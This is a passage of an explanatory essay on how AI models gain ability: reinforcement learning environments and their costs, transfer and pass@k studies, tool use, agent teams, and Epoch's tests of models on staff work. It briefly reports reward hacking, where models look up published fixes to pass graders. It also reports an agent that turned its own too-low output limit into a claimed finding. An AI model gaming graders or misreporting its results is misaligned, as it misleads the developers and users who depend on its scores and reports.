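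Frontier models now do far better. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026, while CompressARC manages about 4 percent. We can't tell from Astra's score how much pretraining contributed, because OpenAI also trained the model extensively with reinforcement learning and lets it reason at length. By Chollet's standard, solving a fifth of the easier puzzles is impressive in a different way, because CompressARC started each one with no experience.

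CompressARC has no broad ability, though. It can't process text, and solving a thousand puzzles doesn't make it any better at the next one. To use the same method on medical records, someone would have to build comparable assumptions about medicine into the network, or pretrain it on many other records so that it could learn them.

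## Training general models on many separate tasks

Post-training trains a model on many separate tasks, such as fixing bugs, filling in spreadsheets and solving mathematics problems, and it accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Developers assemble these tasks one field at a time, much as earlier developers assembled collections of expert systems. The resemblance is closer if the tasks add new skills than if they bring out skills the model already had.

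### How a reinforcement learning environment works

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter, define an environment as the actions a model can take together with the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task adds a prompt and a grader, which is usually a program that scores the result. Training on a single task might go like this:

1. The environment loads a copy of an accounting program with a known bug, and the prompt asks the model to fix it.
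2. The model writes text. Some of it is reasoning, and some is commands to open a file, change a line or run the program. The environment carries out each command and returns the output for the model to read.
3. When the model stops, the grader runs a set of tests. The attempt scores 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
4. The training program repeats the task from the same starting point, perhaps eight times, then compares the scores and adjusts the model's weights.

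Suppose two of the eight attempts pass. The average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. GRPO, a common training method, makes every token in the successful attempts more probable and every token in the failed ones less probable, in proportion to those differences, rescaled by the spread of the scores. Much of what the model does in a successful attempt is irrelevant to the result, but over thousands of tasks the effects of irrelevant actions average out, while useful habits, such as running the tests before stopping, get stronger.

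If all eight attempts get the same score, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing. The people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted tasks that a model already passes at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2 percent, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73 percent chance of at least one success. One interviewee recommended mixing easy and hard tasks, because some tasks that are impossible at first become learnable after more training. Once the model passes a task about 70 percent of the time, the developer may drop it.

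Graders are hard to get right. A model may search the web for a published solution, or look in a software project's later history for the fix it is supposed to write, and training then rewards the cheating. Interviewees named this problem, called reward hacking, as their main concern about quality, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader for it.

### Buying tasks one field at a time

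AI developers started with mathematics and programming because the answers are easy to check, and OpenAI trained o1, its first reasoning model, on them. Developers have since moved into office work, using imitation versions of Excel, Slack, Airbnb and the Bloomberg terminal in which a model can practise making pivot tables or finding the cheapest flat. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 new companies selling training environments and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of imitation websites to train ChatGPT Agent. The AI companies also build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

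| Item | Price reported by Barber and Denain |
|---|---|
| Imitation of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful imitation of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task | About $2,400 |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the normal price |

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 a task, that would pay for half a million tasks. By comparison, Cyc cost about $200 million over four decades. But environments are still a small part of the cost of a model. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

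The work shares some difficulties with building expert systems. One founder said that finding experts is fairly easy but managing them and checking their work is hard, a problem Cyc's managers would have recognised. But while MYCIN's physicians had to state the rule that led to a diagnosis, an accountant who writes a task only has to describe the job and say how to recognise a good result, and the model has to find the method. People can often specify a task this way even when it requires skills they can't put into rules.

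### Drawing out ability or adding it

Pachocki calls such techniques "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from pretraining. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) similarly describes the first results of the project that led to OpenAI's reasoning models, in mid-2023, as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". On this view, a pretrained model can already produce good solutions because it has read many worked examples, but it also imitates the bad ones it has read, and rewards make the good solutions more frequent.

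The small amount of information in a reward supports this view. A verdict of pass or fail carries at most one bit. Half a million tasks with 64 attempts each would give 32 million verdicts, or at most 4 megabytes, compared with terabytes of pretraining data. So what a model knows about French or kidney disease must come almost entirely from pretraining, though it may also learn something from documents it reads during its attempts. The argument is much weaker for skills, because with enough computing power a model can develop a great deal of skill by practicing from a few facts. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and the results of its own games, which also contain very little information, and became better than any person.

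The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the opposite interpretation in his December 2025 essay *Thoughts on AI progress*. He argued that if models were close to learning as people do, companies would not need to train them in advance to use web browsers and spreadsheets, since a new employee learns unfamiliar software on the job. Companies also pay experts large sums for questions and worked answers, and Patel quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compared this to a return of the expert systems era.

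Patel gave the example of a biologist who has to decide whether dots on slides are macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replied that a job contains many such small tasks, which differ between laboratories and change from day to day, so nobody could build a training programme for each.

Ilya Sutskever made a related complaint in his interview with Patel the month before. He described a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second, even though such models score very well on tests. As one explanation, he suggested that researchers choose training environments with the tests in mind. Combined with poor generalisation, this would produce models that do better on tests than in ordinary use.

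Training a model on Excel in advance would be worth the money even if the model were very good at learning on the job. If a company spends $2 million on spreadsheet tasks and 100 million people use the resulting model, the training costs two cents a person, and each user gets a model that already knows the program. Buying an Excel environment therefore doesn't prove that a model couldn't learn Excel on the job. The macrophage example is a better argument because it concerns work too rare or too local to justify an environment.

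Experiments are a better guide than Kaplan's wording to whether reinforcement learning adds skills or unlocks them. Kaplan writes that it "teaches" models to solve science problems and write code, which sounds more like adding skills, but the verb comes from a short description of how companies train models and is too little to infer a theory from.

### Does practice in one subject help with others?

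If environments mostly draw out a general ability, training on mathematics should also help with subjects outside the training. Maggie Huan and colleagues tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They first examined more than 20 open-weight models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics had gained little in other areas.

The researchers then trained two versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, one by imitating written solutions and the other by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. The version trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while the version trained by imitation often lost general abilities. Imitation also changed the model's internal representations and word choice much more than reinforcement learning did. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning uses solutions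 the model already tends to write, so it disturbs less of what the model learned in pretraining.

Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues compared fields more systematically in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). They collected 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six fields. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining data, even when they were trained on problems from other fields. Logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables are rare in that data, and models needed training in the same field to improve much at them.

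This result partly supports both sides. Practice in almost any subject brings out a model's ability in subjects that pretraining covered well, but the other subjects need practice of their own, so the collection grows one field at a time. However, these were fairly small open models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and a stronger base model might need less help with unfamiliar subjects.

Buyers of environments also seem to find transfer limited. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't carry over as well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. But one researcher wanted similar tasks that share skills, which would make little sense if training on one skill didn't help with others.

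Outsiders can't easily test transfer in the best models because they don't know which tasks the companies used for training. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. That is impressive transfer if nobody trained them on the game or anything like it, but if a company bought an imitation of the game for training, the result shows only that the training worked.

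### Could the base model already do it?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues looked for abilities that reinforcement learning had added to models. They gave each model k attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called pass@k. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k rose. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

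Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of two problems 2 percent of the time. Training raises its success rate on the first to 90 percent, but the model stops using the approach that occasionally solved the second, so its success rate on that problem falls to zero. The average score with one attempt rises from 2 to 45 percent. With 128 attempts, the base model has a 92 percent chance of solving each problem, while the trained model almost always solves the first and never solves the second.

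Yue and colleagues also found that the base models assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. In compression terms, the base models could already encode those solutions in relatively few bits. This is good evidence for Pachocki's interpretation, at least for the models and training methods of early 2025.

Pass@k can overstate the ability of base models, though. Answers in AIME, a mathematics contest that researchers often use as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore used another language model to check the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, the trained model outperformed its base model on AIME problems at every number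 of attempts up to 1,024.

Longer training also seems to matter. In *ProRL* (2025), a team at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in five fields. The original model failed at one kind of planning puzzle no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model could solve it without having practised it. The gains were generally largest where the original model had been weakest, and on some mathematics tests the team saw the same narrowing that Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model had already learned from a larger model's solutions, so the experiment doesn't show what pretraining alone had given it.

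Some results were misleading because of the models that researchers chose. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 percentage points on a standard mathematics test when trained with rewards for correct answers, and 21.4 points when trained with random rewards. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the model must already have known how to solve these problems. But random rewards did little for models from other families.

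Mingqi Wu and colleagues then offered another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), that some of the ability training had "drawn out" was probably memory of the test. Given the first 60 percent of a question from the test, the same Qwen model could complete the question word for word more than half of the time, but it couldn't do this for any question in a newer test. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards helped.

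Much of this dispute comes from treating an ability as something a model either has or lacks. Suppose a job takes 20 steps. A base model that gets each step right half the time will complete about one job in a million. If training raises its success rate to 95 percent per step, it will complete 36 percent of jobs. For a single step, this is a modest improvement in something the model could already do. Anyone who needs the whole job done would call it a new ability, because nobody can run a million attempts and pick out the good one. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second matters more as tasks get longer.

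Rising scores at a given loss also can't show whether later training draws out more of what base models contain or adds skills from a longer list of tasks, since both would raise scores. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated the rise at 6.9 ECI points a year for 19 open-weight reasoning models.

### General models with narrow tools

A collection can also form while a system is running. When a language model needs to multiply 48,317 by 9,206, it can write a request in an agreed format instead of the answer. The program that runs the model pauses it, passes the numbers to a calculator and adds the result, 444,806,302, to the text. The model then continues from the updated text. Web search and proof checkers work the same way, though a proof checker may return an error message that helps the model correct its proof.

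These tools are as narrow as the systems of the 1970s, and people wrote many of them by hand. But they rely on a general model to decide that a mortgage question calls for a calculator, or to recognize that a search returned a page about the wrong bank. Connecting a new tool may take only a page of English instructions, whereas Cyc's engineers had to write each new reasoning module into the system.

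A proof checker helps a model more than a calculator does, because it makes unreliable work usable. A model can try a thousand proofs, and the checker will reject the 999 bad ones. No such program exists for marketing plans, so a person would have to read all thousand attempts.

### Teams of agents

In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. A single agent would need to run continuously for about a century to do that much work.

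A team of ten thousand agents consists mostly of copies of one general model, unlike Drexler's services or Minsky's society of simple parts. A coordinating copy divides the problem and writes instructions for the others. One may look for a counterexample, another may try to prove a lemma, and a third may check the proof. Instructions and context determine each copy's role, so the coordinator can turn a prover into a reviewer by sending it a different message. Nobody could turn XCON into MYCIN that way. Each copy is also a complete model that could work alone, unlike the blocks in a mixture-of-experts layer.

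Using several copies of a model helps because each copy can process only a limited amount of text at once, and because many copies can work at the same time. Copies are less useful as independent judges. If three reviewers each independently miss 10 percent of errors, only one error in a thousand gets past all three. Three copies of one model are likely to miss many of the same errors, so the figure could be much closer to one in ten. Including other companies' models or a proof checker avoids some of this overlap.

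Agents don't always coordinate well either. Willison (2026) quotes a review of GPT-6.2 Astra by the developer Theo Browne, who found that it managed large numbers of subagents fairly well. But when Browne asked it to make a new level for the game *Outer Wilds*, it stopped after two hours to ask which of two obscurely named video files one of its reviewers should write to, which no user could have answered. Although the agents shared a language, the coordinator had lost track of what the user knew.

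### Epoch's test on its own work

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models' breadth on work that exams and contests leave out. In October 2026 they gave six models 11 tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. A score of 100 would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong and colleagues point out that the requirements the models met may have been the easy ones, so a score of 65 doesn't mean that they are two-thirds of the way to taking over the task. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

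The models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. A human researcher might also set the limit too low, but would probably look into the blank answers before writing about them.

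Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly level on the ECI. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

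Other tests also show uneven profiles. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives the model a record 170 on the mathematics-only version of the ECI but 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra's successor first across 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law, but still found it weak at software engineering. General ability alone wouldn't produce this pattern. An obvious explanation is that companies train their models on different things, though the gaps on the ECI are small.

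Research is a particularly good test of whether a model can go beyond its training tasks, because a new method can't have been one of them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement.

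The models were weakest at the tasks that are hardest to grade automatically. No program can reliably tell whether a chart is elegant or a research plan is worth following, so developers have few good training environments for such work. This pattern of weakness fits Patel's view that models mainly acquire the skills someone trains them in. It also fits a simpler explanation, that judgment is hard to learn for the same reasons it is hard to score, and that models would remain weak at it even if good environments existed.

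Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff already use AI for part of that work. A person still designs the finished graphics.
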